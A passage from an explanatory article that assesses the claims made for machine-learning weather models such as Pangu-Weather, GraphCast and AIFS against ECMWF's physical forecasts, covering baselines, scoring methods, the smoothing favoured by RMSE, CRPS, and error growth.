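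The choice of year matters less. Rasp and colleagues scored the models on both 2018 and 2020 and found only small changes in their relative positions. But a year of forecasts is less evidence than it seems, because forecasts that start 12 hours apart cover much of the same weather and tend to be good or bad together. Lam and colleagues had about 730 forecasts from 2018. After correcting for this, they estimated that these were equivalent to between 16 and 501 independent forecasts, depending on the variable, level and lead time. Their finding that GraphCast was significantly better on 89.9% of targets includes this correction.

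The scoring grid has little effect on which model scores best. Lam and colleagues used a 0.25-degree grid, while WeatherBench 2 uses a 1.5-degree one. Rasp and colleagues found that the errors change considerably with the grid, but the relative differences between models stay consistent.

A bigger gap in these tests is that, like the comparisons of 2021, they scored the IFS without post-processing, the statistical correction of systematic errors. Rasp and colleagues cite studies in which post-processing improved probability forecasts by up to 20%, depending on the variable, and they consider a post-processed physical model the fairer baseline. None of the main papers of 2022 and 2023 made that comparison. Post-processing might improve the networks' forecasts too, so it is hard to say how much their lead would shrink.

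### What Pangu-Weather was compared with

Judging by their preprint, Bi and colleagues probably used the control run of ECMWF's ensemble as their baseline, although they call it the "operational IFS", which many readers would take to mean HRES. They took the forecasts from TIGGE, a public archive of ensemble forecasts, and chose their variables to allow a fair comparison with ECMWF's "control forecast". They also describe their 0.25-degree grid as comparable to the control forecast's. They used HRES only for tropical cyclones, where they call it "a stronger competitor". In 2018, the control run's grid spacing was about 18 km, twice that of HRES.

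The weaker baseline probably made little difference to Pangu-Weather's headline result, its lead on Z500 at five days, though it might have increased the model's lead on temperature at short range. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues later ran the IFS on a 28 km grid to see what HRES's finer grid contributes. The coarse run was clearly worse than HRES at forecasting temperature at 850 hPa two days ahead, but its Z500 errors were almost the same, as were its errors for both variables at day 6.

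The IFS's five-day error of 333.7 m²/s² is also close to the 334 in the original WeatherBench, almost certainly by coincidence. Copying that figure would have been a serious mistake, because WeatherBench covers 2017 and 2018 on a grid with a spacing of 5.6 degrees. Bi and colleagues attribute their number to TIGGE forecasts for 2018 without December, which they could not obtain because of a server error at ECMWF. Their other figures differ slightly from WeatherBench's, with a three-day error of 152.8 against 154 and a five-day error for 850 hPa temperature of 2.06 °C against 2.03 °C. They also explain that they avoided WeatherBench's scores for these two variables because those scores include 2017, a year in Pangu-Weather's training data. Both sets of numbers describe the same forecast system in overlapping years, so they should be close.

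Some of the surface scores came from WeatherBench and the FourCastNet charts, because ECMWF's data service was unavailable from September to November. To match FourCastNet's test dates, Bi and colleagues scored wind at 10 m every two days and temperature at 2 m only every nine days, or about 40 start dates in the year.

This was untidy, but it doesn't seem to have caused Pangu-Weather's lead over the IFS. When the team scored temperature every six hours, the model's five-day error changed only from 1.53 to 1.52 °C. On WeatherBench's coarse grid, its error was 1.51 °C and the IFS's was 1.77 °C, nearly the same gap as in the main comparison.

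The *Nature* version still names TIGGE as the source of the IFS forecasts. Bi and colleagues limit their main claim to reanalysis data. They also added a warning that their cyclone comparison with HRES is "somewhat unfair", because HRES started from the operational analysis and Pangu-Weather from reanalysis data. The same objection applies to their main scores. They write that the model's performance in real-world applications needs further investigation.

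### ECMWF's rerun from the same analysis

ECMWF released such an investigation in July 2023, the month the *Nature* paper appeared. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues installed Pangu-Weather on ECMWF's computers and started it from the operational analysis, as HRES does. They ran only the 24-hour network, for ten steps. They used several other forecasts to help separate the effects of the model, the grid and the starting state.

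| Forecast | Grid | Starting state |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 9 km | Operational analysis |
| Pangu-Weather | 28 km | Operational analysis |
| IFS at lower resolution | 28 km | Operational analysis |
| Pangu-Weather from ERA5 | 28 km | ERA5 |
| ERA5 forecast (2016 version of the IFS) | 28 km | ERA5 |
| Ensemble and its mean | 18 km | Ensemble of operational analyses |

The test covered March 2022 to February 2023, outside Pangu-Weather's training and validation years. The team scored Z500 and temperature at 850 hPa over the northern hemisphere against the operational analysis, on a 1.5-degree grid.

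This test was harder for Pangu-Weather than the one its developers had run. Its forecasts started from operational analyses, which lacked the extra observations in ERA5 and were not in its training data. It was also compared with a newer version of the IFS, and the reference data now favoured HRES because they came from the same system. The team did not fine-tune Pangu-Weather on operational analyses, although they expected an optimal system to include that step.

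In the winter of 2022/23, Pangu-Weather's RMSE was as good as HRES's for both variables at lead times beyond three days. It was also lower than that of the ERA5 forecasts, so Pangu-Weather was more accurate than the 2016 version of the IFS that had produced its training data, though part of this advantage may come from Pangu-Weather's newer starting state. The ensemble mean had the lowest RMSE, as it usually does at longer range.

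At two days, Pangu-Weather was worse than HRES on Z500, especially in summer. The team traced this to the central Arctic, where the network's errors in Z500 and sea-level pressure grew quickly. At longer lead times, other errors were large enough to hide the problem. The team describe the network's two-day forecasts of temperature at 850 hPa as better than those from HRES, though its errors were noticeably larger in winter.

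Pangu-Weather's forecasts were generally better up to about day 4 when they started from the operational analysis rather than ERA5. The operational analysis comes from a newer system with a finer grid, and the test also treated it as the truth. Forecasts that started from ERA5 therefore had an error at hour zero, the same disadvantage HRES has when ERA5 is treated as the truth. The result doesn't show which starting state is closer to the real atmosphere, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that ERA5's extra observations help.

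### A growing bias

Bias is the average error with its sign kept, so it shows whether a forecast is systematically too high or too low. Pangu-Weather's bias grew much faster than HRES's, particularly for Z500. It grew almost linearly with lead time, and continued to do so when Ben Bouallègue and colleagues extended the forecasts, whereas the biases of HRES and the ERA5 forecasts levelled off.

A forecast can have a substantial bias and still match another on RMSE, because

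$$\mathrm{RMSE}^2 = \mathrm{bias}^2 + \mathrm{scatter}^2$$

where scatter is the typical size of the error after subtracting the bias. With an RMSE of 50 m and a bias of 10 m, removing the bias completely would lower the RMSE only to 49 m. (These numbers are invented.) Users may still care about the bias, because it shifts every forecast in the same direction. Post-processing can correct much of it, since it is systematic.

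In WeatherBench 2, by contrast, the networks tended to have a lower average bias than the physical models, especially at short lead times. Rasp and colleagues measured the networks against ERA5, the same dataset used to train them. They also warn that one year is a small sample for estimating bias. In 2020, for example, every model was too cold over Siberia because none fully predicted a persistent heat wave there. The two results together suggest that a network reproduces the average state of ERA5 well but will not necessarily match a different analysis.

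### Weather stations and shared failures

Testing forecasts against weather stations avoids having to choose between two analyses. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues compared forecasts of temperature at 2 m with measurements from European stations in the summer of 2022 and the following winter, after correcting the forecasts for differences in altitude. The results were much the same as against the analysis. Pangu-Weather's RMSE was good, its bias grew with lead time in summer, and the ensemble mean was the most accurate from day 4 onward. This agreement shows that the network's skill goes beyond reproducing ERA5. The tests of heat and cold were also encouraging, but the network made tropical cyclones too weak.

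Pangu-Weather and HRES also tended to make large errors on the same days. For Z500 over Europe six days ahead, their daily errors had a correlation of 0.54 over the winter, so about 29% of the day-to-day variation in one model's error was associated with variation in the other's. Both forecast the weather of 6 February 2023 very badly. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues take this as a sign that the network and the physical model are similarly sensitive to chaos. But both forecasts started from the same analysis, so an error in it could also have spoiled both.

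In WeatherBench 2's main runs, the networks started from ERA5 and HRES started from the operational analysis. Rasp and colleagues still found shared failures over Europe, for example around 19 March 2020. But around 11 August 2020, HRES and the ensemble did badly while the networks did well, and the reverse happened on other dates. Some weather situations therefore seem hard for any model, though the networks also have failures of their own.

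### WeatherBench 2

In WeatherBench 2, Rasp and colleagues tested several networks in the same way on all the forecasts started at midnight and noon in 2020. They scored the networks, which started from ERA5, against ERA5, and the IFS forecasts against the operational starting states. This removed the error at hour zero, but the networks still had the advantage of six more hours of observations. Rasp and colleagues accepted this advantage because the ensemble and the ERA5 forecasts were available only for midnight and noon, and most developers had also used those times.

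WeatherBench 2 is less independent of GraphCast than of the other models, because four of its authors also worked on GraphCast. However, three ECMWF scientists contributed to the benchmark, and its code and data are public, so others can check the scores.

Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FuXi all scored well against HRES, with results similar to those in their own papers. HRES was still the best at forecasting rain, according to a score that classes each forecast as dry, light or heavy.

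Rasp and colleagues also included versions of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast that started from the same operational states as HRES. The GraphCast version was trained further on operational data, while Pangu-Weather ran unchanged. Both scored very similarly to the versions started from ERA5. Losing ERA5's extra observations evidently did not reduce the networks' skill, perhaps because the newer operational analysis compensated for the loss.

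Pangu-Weather did somewhat better in WeatherBench 2 than in ECMWF's test. In WeatherBench 2, the ERA5 version led HRES and the operational version scored about the same, but in ECMWF's test Ben Bouallègue and colleagues found only parity beyond day 3. WeatherBench 2 covers the whole globe in 2020, while the ECMWF test covers the northern hemisphere two years later, with a newer IFS. Neither paper separates the effects of these differences. The safer conclusion is that the original Pangu-Weather was on par with the HRES of 2022/23, because ECMWF ran its test as it would run a real forecast.

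### AIFS: ECMWF's own model in operation

ECMWF later built its own machine-learning model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), the single-forecast version, AIFS Single, became fully operational on 25 February 2025. The ensemble version, AIFS ENS, followed on 1 July 2025. Both run four times a day and forecast up to 15 days ahead.

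AIFS gets the additional training on operational analyses that Pangu-Weather lacked in ECMWF's 2023 test. For the second version of AIFS ENS, ECMWF trained the model for 300,000 steps on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022, then for 7,900 steps on operational analyses from 2018 to 2024. AIFS and the IFS both start from the operational analysis, so comparing them avoids the problems with starting states and observation windows.

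Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS was more skilful than the IFS for most upper-air and surface variables. Its errors were typically 5 to 15% lower in the medium range. This holds both for AIFS Single against the IFS control forecast and for AIFS ENS against the IFS ensemble. The ensemble result goes further than the main papers of 2022 and 2023, whose networks beat HRES but not the ensemble. Rain forecasts improved by about 10%, equivalent to half a day to a day of lead time. AIFS also predicted the positions of tropical cyclones better, but not their intensity. A chart of 2 m temperature extends the comparison of the two ensembles to February 2026.

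In November 2024, ECMWF upgraded the IFS, bringing the largest gain in the ensemble's upper-air scores from a single upgrade since 2011. AIFS still scored better than the upgraded IFS.

Some of the lead at the surface may come from correcting the IFS's systematic errors. AIFS does particularly well on 2 m temperature in calm winter weather, where the IFS has known weaknesses, and an evaluation talk at ECMWF lists improvement on the IFS's systematic errors among AIFS's strengths. Post-processing might give the IFS part of the same gain. Correcting systematic errors is less likely to explain the better upper-air scores.

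ECMWF's Technical Advisory Committee, which reviews the forecasts each year, noted in October 2025 that machine-learning forecasts were ahead for many variables and changed less from one run to the next. It added that AIFS performed about as well as several other machine-learning models, and that their skill had fallen slightly over the previous 12 months. Haiden and Chevallier do not give a reason for the decline.

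### When the starting analysis changes

AIFS still depends on the IFS for its starting state, so a change in the IFS can make its forecasts worse. After one upgrade altered the soil moisture in the analysis, AIFS Single produced blobs of rain far from any real weather system. ECMWF (2026) calls this "rain pox" in a presentation. The network had learned to predict rain from soil moisture, although the main physical influence runs from rain to soil moisture. ECMWF corrected the starting data and retrained the network with less weight on soil moisture in the loss, which also improved the scores a little.

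The next major IFS upgrade, Cycle 50r1, caused a broader problem. It was scheduled for May 2026, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. The upgrade changed how the IFS represents the ocean and sea ice, which also changed the analysis. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that errors in 2 m temperature rose by up to 20% when ECMWF started the first version of AIFS from the new analysis.

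ECMWF prepared a second version of AIFS to go with the upgrade, but had only about five months of trial data from the new IFS. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* that a final round of training on the trial data alone worked poorly, because the network either memorized the data or failed to learn the new conditions. Mixing the trial data with older operational analyses worked better.

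The new version still had trouble in the Arctic. When ECMWF scored each version against the analysis it had started from, the new version's errors in 2 m temperature there were up to 30% higher than those of the previous version with the previous analysis. Part of this apparent increase reflects the change in the reference analysis rather than a worse forecast. The increase was less evident against observations, and by that measure AIFS ENS was generally still better there than the new IFS.

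Outside the Arctic, the second version of AIFS Single brought clear gains. Clare and colleagues report wave-height errors about 10% lower than those of the new IFS, measured against satellite data, and better forecasts of snow cover. At 50 and 100 hPa, where GraphCast had been weakest against HRES, the second version gained three days of skill over the first. ECMWF also made the model's forecasts less smooth, which slightly raised RMSE at longer lead times.

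### How far each claim held

The table compares the main claim for each model with the test behind it and the later evidence.

| Model | Headline claim | How its developers tested it | How far it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler, February 2022 | Comparable to the American and ECMWF models | Start from ERA5; official 2020 scores for the physical models; six-hour correction for later observations | Generally ahead of the American model but behind ECMWF's, by his own chart |
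| FourCastNet, February 2022 | Matches the IFS at short range and beats it on small-scale variables | Start from ERA5 and scores against ERA5, 2018; IFS on an 18 km grid | Only for some variables up to about two days, when scoring against ERA5 hurts the IFS most; clearly behind at five days |
| Pangu-Weather, November 2022 | More accurate than the IFS on every variable, up to a week | Start from ERA5 and scores against ERA5, 2018; baseline probably the ensemble's control run | Good scores in WeatherBench 2; from the same analysis as HRES, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues found equal RMSE beyond day 3, worse Z500 at day 2 and a growing bias |
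| GraphCast, December 2022 | Lower error than HRES on 90% of targets | In the 2023 revision, separate reference data and equally late observations, 2018 | Well supported below the stratosphere; Rasp and colleagues found similar scores from operational analyses after extra training |
| FengWu, April 2023 | Useful Z500 forecasts up to 10.75 days ahead | Start from ERA5 at midnight and noon, 2018 | Longer than HRES, but only slightly longer than the ensemble mean's typical limit; not in WeatherBench 2 |
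| FuXi, June 2023 | Comparable to the ensemble mean over 15 days | Start from ERA5 at midnight and noon, 2018 | Ahead of HRES in WeatherBench 2, but ahead of the ensemble mean only up to day 3 to 6 |
| AIFS, 2025 | Errors typically 5 to 15% below those of the IFS | Daily operation from the same analysis as the IFS | Held against an improved IFS in 2025; needs retraining when the analysis changes substantially |

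## Why squared-error scores favour smooth forecasts

Most of these comparisons use RMSE, which favours forecasts that are smoother than real weather. When the outcome is uncertain, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, even if that average could never occur. Training pushed the networks towards such averages, while the IFS's equations keep producing sharp weather systems. Part of the networks' lead could therefore come from blurring, the loss of fine detail and extreme values.

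### Averages and misplaced storms

For the weather $Y$ at one point and a forecast $f$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-Y)^2\bigr] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \bigl(f-\mathbb{E}[Y]\bigr)^2$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all outcomes that are still possible when the forecast starts. The variance, $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, measures how widely the outcomes scatter, and no choice of $f$ can reduce it. The second term is zero only when $f$ equals the average outcome.

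Suppose a storm will add 10 units of rain at place A or at place B, with equal chance. A forecaster who picks A makes no error half of the time. The other half, the forecast is wrong by 10 at both places and the squared errors add up to 200, so the expected total is 100. Forecasting 5 at both places gives 25 + 25 = 50 every time, even though the storm never brings 5 units to both.

A forecast of no storm always has an error score of 100, half that of a forecast with a well-formed storm in the wrong place. Meteorologists call this the double penalty because a displaced storm counts once as a miss where the storm struck and again as a false alarm where it was forecast. Getting the storm's size, strength and timing right does not reduce this penalty.

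Hedging reduces the expected squared error less when the forecaster is more certain. If the storm has an 80% chance of hitting A and otherwise hits B, the best forecast is 8 at A and 2 at B, with an expected squared error of 32, against 40 for forecasting 10 at A and 0 at B. Uncertainty grows with lead time, and the forecast that minimizes expected squared error gets smoother as it does. Pangu-Weather was trained on absolute error, which has a similar effect, but the forecast that minimizes it is the median. If the storm is equally likely to hit any of three places, the median at each is zero, so the forecast shows no storm.

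Squared error would penalise even a perfect physical model. Its forecast would be one realistic outcome drawn from all the possible ones, and the actual weather would be another. The expected squared difference between two such draws is twice the variance, so at long range the model's RMSE would be √2 times that of a perfect ensemble's mean, or 41% higher. In *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (2024), Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues trace this result to work by Cecil Leith in 1974.

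At shorter range there is less to gain. Take a forecast whose departures from normal are as large as the real ones. Multiplying them all by the ACC gives the lowest squared error that uniform damping can achieve, and changes the RMSE by the factor

$$\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{damped}}}{\mathrm{RMSE}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\mathrm{ACC}}{2}}$$

This damping lowers the RMSE by about 1% at an ACC of 0.95, 5% at 0.8 and 11% at 0.6. GraphCast's lead over HRES on Z500 was 7 to 14%, so damping alone could produce a lead of that size late in the forecast but not in the first few days. Uniform damping leaves the ACC unchanged, but smoothing that removes only the unpredictable details raises the ACC as well as lowering the RMSE.

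*A Machine Learning Outlook* (2023) also shows this effect in a real five-day forecast of Storm Darcy, which brought snow and high winds to north-western Europe in February 2021. Deliberately blurring the forecast from the American GFS model lowered its RMSE by 0.1 kg/m², more than a third of the 0.28 kg/m² reduction from correcting it with a trained neural network.

### The case against RMSE as a referee

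A network trained on squared error is scored on the same quantity it learned to minimize, while a physical model has no such target. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, warn that this may give the networks an unfair advantage. ECMWF could lower the RMSE of HRES by smoothing its output. But as Brenowitz and colleagues point out, developers of physical models generally try to keep single forecasts sharp. They judge these forecasts partly on whether big storms have realistic winds and rain.

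Brenowitz and colleagues also show how training produces the smoothing. They trained versions of FourCastNet's spherical successor on rollouts of 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 and 11 six-hour steps. A network trained to minimize squared error three days ahead learns to remove whatever it cannot predict at that range. Longer training rollouts considerably reduced the RMSE of single forecasts of 850 hPa temperature. The error of the ensemble mean improved much less, and the forecasts in the ensemble differed less from one another as the rollouts lengthened, so most of the apparent gain came from lower variance.

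They go further and argue that any model with better single-forecast scores at long lead times gets them by artificially reducing variance. That would be true if the comparison were with a perfect physical model. HRES isn't perfect, so a network can also beat it by having smaller model errors. The experiment covered only one family of networks, so it doesn't show how much each cause contributes in others.

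### Blurring both forecasts

Lam and colleagues tested whether GraphCast's advantage would survive if HRES could blur too. They split each forecast map into waves of different lengths and multiplied each wave by a factor between keeping and removing it. For waves of length $l$, the least-squares choice is

$$b_l = \frac{\sum \hat f_l\, f_l}{\sum \hat f_l^{\,2}}$$

where $\hat f_l$ is the strength of a wave in the forecast and $f_l$ its real strength, with the sums taken over all waves of that length in many forecasts. If the forecast waves have no relation to the real ones, the factor is zero and the filter removes them. The team fitted separate factors for every variable, level and lead time on forecasts for 2017, then applied them to both models' forecasts for 2018.

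With both models' forecasts blurred, GraphCast still had the lower error on 88.0% of the 1,380 targets, compared with 90.3% without blurring. Blurring generally narrowed the gap between the models but rarely changed their ranking. HRES needed more blurring than GraphCast because GraphCast's forecasts were already somewhat blurred.

The filter can't reproduce all the hedging a network may have learned. It treats all places alike, so it must either blur predictable detail along coasts and mountains or leave unpredictable detail elsewhere. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the filter less effective for temperature at 2 m. It also applies the same factors in quiet and stormy weeks, while a network can blur one uncertain storm and leave the rest of the map sharp. The test rules out simple smoothing as the explanation for GraphCast's lead, but more selective smoothing could still account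 for part of it.

Lam and colleagues also blurred the forecasts from versions of GraphCast trained on rollouts of different lengths. Blurring generally reduced a version's errors only beyond the lead times it had trained on, which suggests that training had already smoothed its forecasts by about the right amount up to then. Versions trained on longer rollouts still had lower errors after blurring, so the longer rollouts had also improved the forecasts in other ways.

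### Forecast activity

Ben Bouallègue and colleagues checked for smoothing more directly in ECMWF's test of Pangu-Weather. They measured forecast activity, the standard deviation of the forecast's departures from normal:

$$\mathrm{activity} = \sqrt{\overline{\bigl[(f-c)-\overline{(f-c)}\bigr]^2}}$$

Here $c$ is the normal value and the bars denote area-weighted averages. A forecast with weak highs and lows has low activity. On the three-cell planet from the RMSE example, the forecast has an activity of 30 m and the real weather about 50 m.

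In the winter of 2022/23, Pangu-Weather's activity was close to that of the IFS for both Z500 and 850 hPa temperature. Its Z500 activity declined slightly with lead time, but the decline was not statistically significant. The ensemble mean lost activity steadily, as expected of an average. Pangu-Weather therefore matched HRES on RMSE beyond day 3 without weakening its large highs and lows.

Large weather systems dominate this measure, so it reveals little about fine detail. Pangu-Weather's maps were visibly smoother than those of the IFS. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues report that the smoothing did not increase with lead time, but they did not publish the spectra. In Bonavita's analysis, however, Pangu-Weather's small-scale energy decreased as the forecast went on. Both report that small scales are too weak, but whether they weaken further with lead time remains unresolved.

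### Scoring probabilities instead

Another way around the objection is to turn each single forecast into probabilities and score those. The usual score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\bigr)^2\,dx = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

$F(x)$ is the forecast probability of a value no higher than $x$, and $y$ is the observed value. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}$ is 1 if $y\le x$ and 0 otherwise. In the second form, $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term penalizes distance from the outcome, while the second rewards spread, so a forecaster gets a better score by stating the real uncertainty. For a single forecast without probabilities, the spread is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error.

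The table applies both scores to the storm example, adding up the results for the two places.

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units at A | 100 | 10 |
| 5 units at both places | 50 | 10 |
| No storm | 100 | 10 |
| 50% chance of 10 units at each place | 50, for its average | 5 |

Squared error gives the blurred forecast a better score than the bold one. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) rates those two equally and gives a better score only to the forecast that states the probabilities.

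Brenowitz and colleagues built a small ensemble for each model by combining nine existing single forecasts for the same moment, started 12 hours apart, from two days before the nominal start to two days after it. Nobody could use such an ensemble for real forecasting, because some members start after the nominal start, but they built every model's ensemble the same way. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather beat HRES on the RMSE of single forecasts for 2018, and GraphCast's lead grew with lead time. All three were nearly tied on the CRPS. Pangu-Weather had the lowest CRPS for Z500 at many lead times, although GraphCast was better on RMSE. GraphCast's nine forecasts were too similar to one another, which fits its training on long rollouts.

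Gneiting and colleagues used statistical post-processing instead. For each grid point, variable and lead time, they took the 732 forecasts of 2020 and the corresponding outcomes, and found the probability distributions with the lowest average CRPS, on the sole condition that a higher forecast must not lead to a lower distribution. They call this minimum the potential CRPS. It is unaffected by any adjustment that keeps the forecasts in the same order, such as halving all the forecast departures. In a simulation with four versions of the same forecast, the RMSE ranged from 7.58 to 12.46, while the potential CRPS was 3.52 for all four.

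They scored sea-level pressure, 2 m temperature and 10 m wind speed at five lead times from one to ten days, with all models starting from ECMWF's operational analysis:

| Variable | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-level pressure | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | HRES |
| 10 m wind speed | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | HRES |
| 2 m temperature | GraphCast | HRES | Pangu-Weather |

GraphCast ranked first in every case, and the other two usually, but not always, kept the same order on pressure and wind. All three models received the same correction, which also answers much of the complaint that earlier tests had compared networks with uncorrected physical forecasts. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) later extended the potential CRPS to extremes. The potential CRPS of HRES was very close to the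 actual CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble, which suggests that the score measures performance forecasters can achieve in practice.

The two methods give different results for GraphCast because they get the forecast spread from different sources. Gneiting and colleagues used post-processing to supply the uncertainty for every model, so a model wasn't penalised for having too little spread of its own. Brenowitz and colleagues relied on each model's own spread, and GraphCast's was too small. They also scored upper-air fields, while Gneiting and colleagues scored surface weather.

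The potential CRPS can also favour blurred forecasts. Suppose half of all days in the storm example are calm, and forecasters know which. A blurred forecast of 5 units then indicates an uncertain day, and post-processing can turn it into a 50% chance. A bold forecast of 0 at place A may mean a calm day or a storm expected at B, and post-processing can't separate the two cases. The potential CRPS at A is 1.25 for the blurred forecast and 1.67 for the bold one. So GraphCast's first place shows that its forecasts contain more usable information about the weather at each point, but some of that information may come from the blurring.

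### The ensemble mean as a rival

The mean of ECMWF's ensemble is a fairer RMSE benchmark for these networks. It estimates the average of the possible outcomes, and training on squared error pushes a network towards that same average. Neither incurs the double penalty for committing to one outcome. The ensemble mean is not a plausible state of the atmosphere, but neither is a heavily blurred network forecast.

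In the 2020 tests by Rasp and colleagues, the ensemble mean scored better than HRES after about two days for pressure and temperature, and after about 12 hours for wind and humidity. The best single-forecast networks stayed ahead of the ensemble mean until day 3 to 6.

That early lead is good evidence of the networks' skill. At day 2 the ensemble members still agree closely and averaging them removes little detail, so smoothing can't explain much of the lead. Starting from ERA5 gave the networks the benefit of later observations, but the versions started from operational analyses scored about the same. At day 8 or 10 the ensemble mean scores better than the networks, so a network that beats HRES at that range has not beaten ECMWF's whole system.

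### Energy, balance and the butterfly effect

A forecast can have low errors and still not behave like a real atmosphere. One check is the energy spectrum, which shows how much variation a map contains at each wavelength. Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast had too little variation at short and medium wavelengths, and that the shortage grew with lead time. Its spectrum also had small false peaks at about 100 km, probably created when data pass between the grid and the mesh. These wavelengths contribute little to the total variation, so they hardly affect RMSE. Bonavita found that Pangu-Weather's spectra also differed from those of ECMWF's ensemble mean, so its forecasts are not true ensemble means, even though they are too smooth for a real atmosphere.

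Another check is whether wind and pressure fit together. Outside the tropics and away from the ground, the force from pressure differences nearly balances the effect of the Earth's rotation. This geostrophic balance gives the wind as

$$u_g = -\frac{1}{f_c}\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial y}, \qquad v_g = \frac{1}{f_c}\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x}, \qquad f_c = 2\Omega\sin\phi$$

where $u_g$ and $v_g$ are the eastward and northward winds, $\Phi$ is the geopotential, $\Omega$ the Earth's rate of rotation and $\phi$ the latitude. If the 500 hPa level drops by 100 m over 1,000 km towards the north pole at 45 degrees north, the balanced wind is a westerly of about 10 m/s. A network predicts wind and geopotential as separate numbers, and nothing in a squared-error loss forces them to agree.

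Blurring alone does not upset this balance, because the equations are linear, so the average of two balanced states is also balanced. A network upsets the balance if it blurs wind more than geopotential or adds noise to one of them. Charlton-Perez (2023), in *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, examined forecasts of Storm Ciarán, which struck north-western Europe in November 2023. Several networks had noisy geopotential fields, and the winds calculated from them were noisy too. After light smoothing, the fields looked plausible, and the relation between actual and balanced wind was not clearly different from that in physical models. This result is reassuring, but it is based on only one storm.

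Later work suggests that training can improve the balance. *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* (2025) compares two versions of a network trained under different constraints. Both roughly kept the balance, but it was steadier in the version whose constraints applied to a condensed representation of the atmosphere that links the variables.

Lassen and colleagues show that a model can pass every such test of known balances and still predict the atmosphere's evolution wrongly. They compared Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FengWu with the ERA5 reanalysis and found that each network's stratospheric dynamics differed from the reanalysis in a different way. Ordinary forecast errors did not reveal these differences.

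The networks do not reproduce the way very small errors in the starting state grow. In the real atmosphere, and in good physical models, small errors grow fastest at the smallest scales and then spread to larger ones. The smaller the initial error, the faster it grows at first. This is the butterfly effect in the strict sense, and it sets a limit to forecasting that better observations cannot remove. In 2023 Selz and Craig found that Pangu-Weather does not reproduce this effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, confirm this with networks of their own. Errors of every size grew at the same exponential rate in the networks, whereas in ICON, a German physical model, the tiniest errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two.

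If errors doubled every two days whatever their size (an invented figure), cutting the initial error to a thousandth would extend the forecast by about 20 days, since a thousand is about ten doublings. With a real butterfly effect, each further cut would add less time than the one before. Networks don't reproduce this effect, so they are a poor guide to how far ahead anyone could ever forecast. For larger starting errors, the networks and physical models behaved similarly, so the defect may matter little in everyday forecasts.

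Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the lack of a butterfly effect, the rapid growth of small errors, to missing detail in the training data rather than to squared error. They trained 12 networks with the same design and the same squared-error loss on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals gave accurate forecasts without a butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at the shortest interval showed rapid error growth much like the real system's, but their forecast errors were about seven times larger. A network can learn how small, fast processes affect the large scales on average without reproducing their rapid error growth.

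Pangu-Weather fits this pattern. When the team ran its four networks separately, error growth became more like the butterfly effect, in which small errors grow rapidly, as the time step fell from 24 hours to one hour. The useful range of the forecasts dropped from 9.3 days to 2.0. This evidence is harder to interpret than the toy experiment, because the one-hour network also produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains, and some of the rapid growth may come from a flaw in that network.

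Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict the past. On ERA5, their predictions remained useful for 6.5 days backwards, compared with 9.1 days forwards. A physical model can't do this, because friction and mixing destroy information, and running the equations in reverse makes small errors grow rapidly. The backward skill shows that the networks have learned relations between successive large-scale states, and these relations need not be consistent with the physics that produced those states.

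### Training for probabilities

Newer networks avoid most of the blurring by producing many possible forecasts instead of one average. GenCast, Google DeepMind's successor to GraphCast, is a diffusion model, which starts each step from random noise and gradually turns it into a plausible next state of the atmosphere. Different noise gives a different forecast, so a storm can be sharp in every forecast while its position varies between them. According to Brenowitz and colleagues, GenCast's developers dropped the long training rollouts that had lowered GraphCast's RMSE.

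AIFS-CRPS, the ECMWF model behind AIFS ENS, uses the CRPS as its training loss. The network makes several forecasts from the same starting conditions with different random inputs, and the loss is their average distance from the outcome minus half their average distance from each other. In the storm example, a network that always forecasts 5 units at both places has an expected loss of 10. One that puts the whole storm at A or B at random has an expected loss of 5, so training with this loss favours sharp forecasts.

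The loss is still computed separately at each place. A network that used separate coin tosses for A and B would also score 5, though it would sometimes forecast two storms and sometimes none. The loss itself does not prevent such unrealistic patterns, and forecasts can end up with too much small-scale variation instead of too little. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that most networks trained on squared error lose kinetic energy during a forecast, while FourCastNet 3, trained on the CRPS, gains it.

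Error growth looks more realistic in these models. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) compares GenCast, AIFS ENS, FourCastNet 3 and the ensemble version of NeuralGCM, Google's hybrid of physical equations and a neural network. In all four, differences between forecasts spread from small scales to large ones, roughly as the butterfly effect requires. In their later work, Selz and Craig had not found the effect in generative networks either. Both results may hold, because a model that adds new randomness makes its forecasts drift apart even without any error in the starting state.

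## Tropical cyclones and extreme weather

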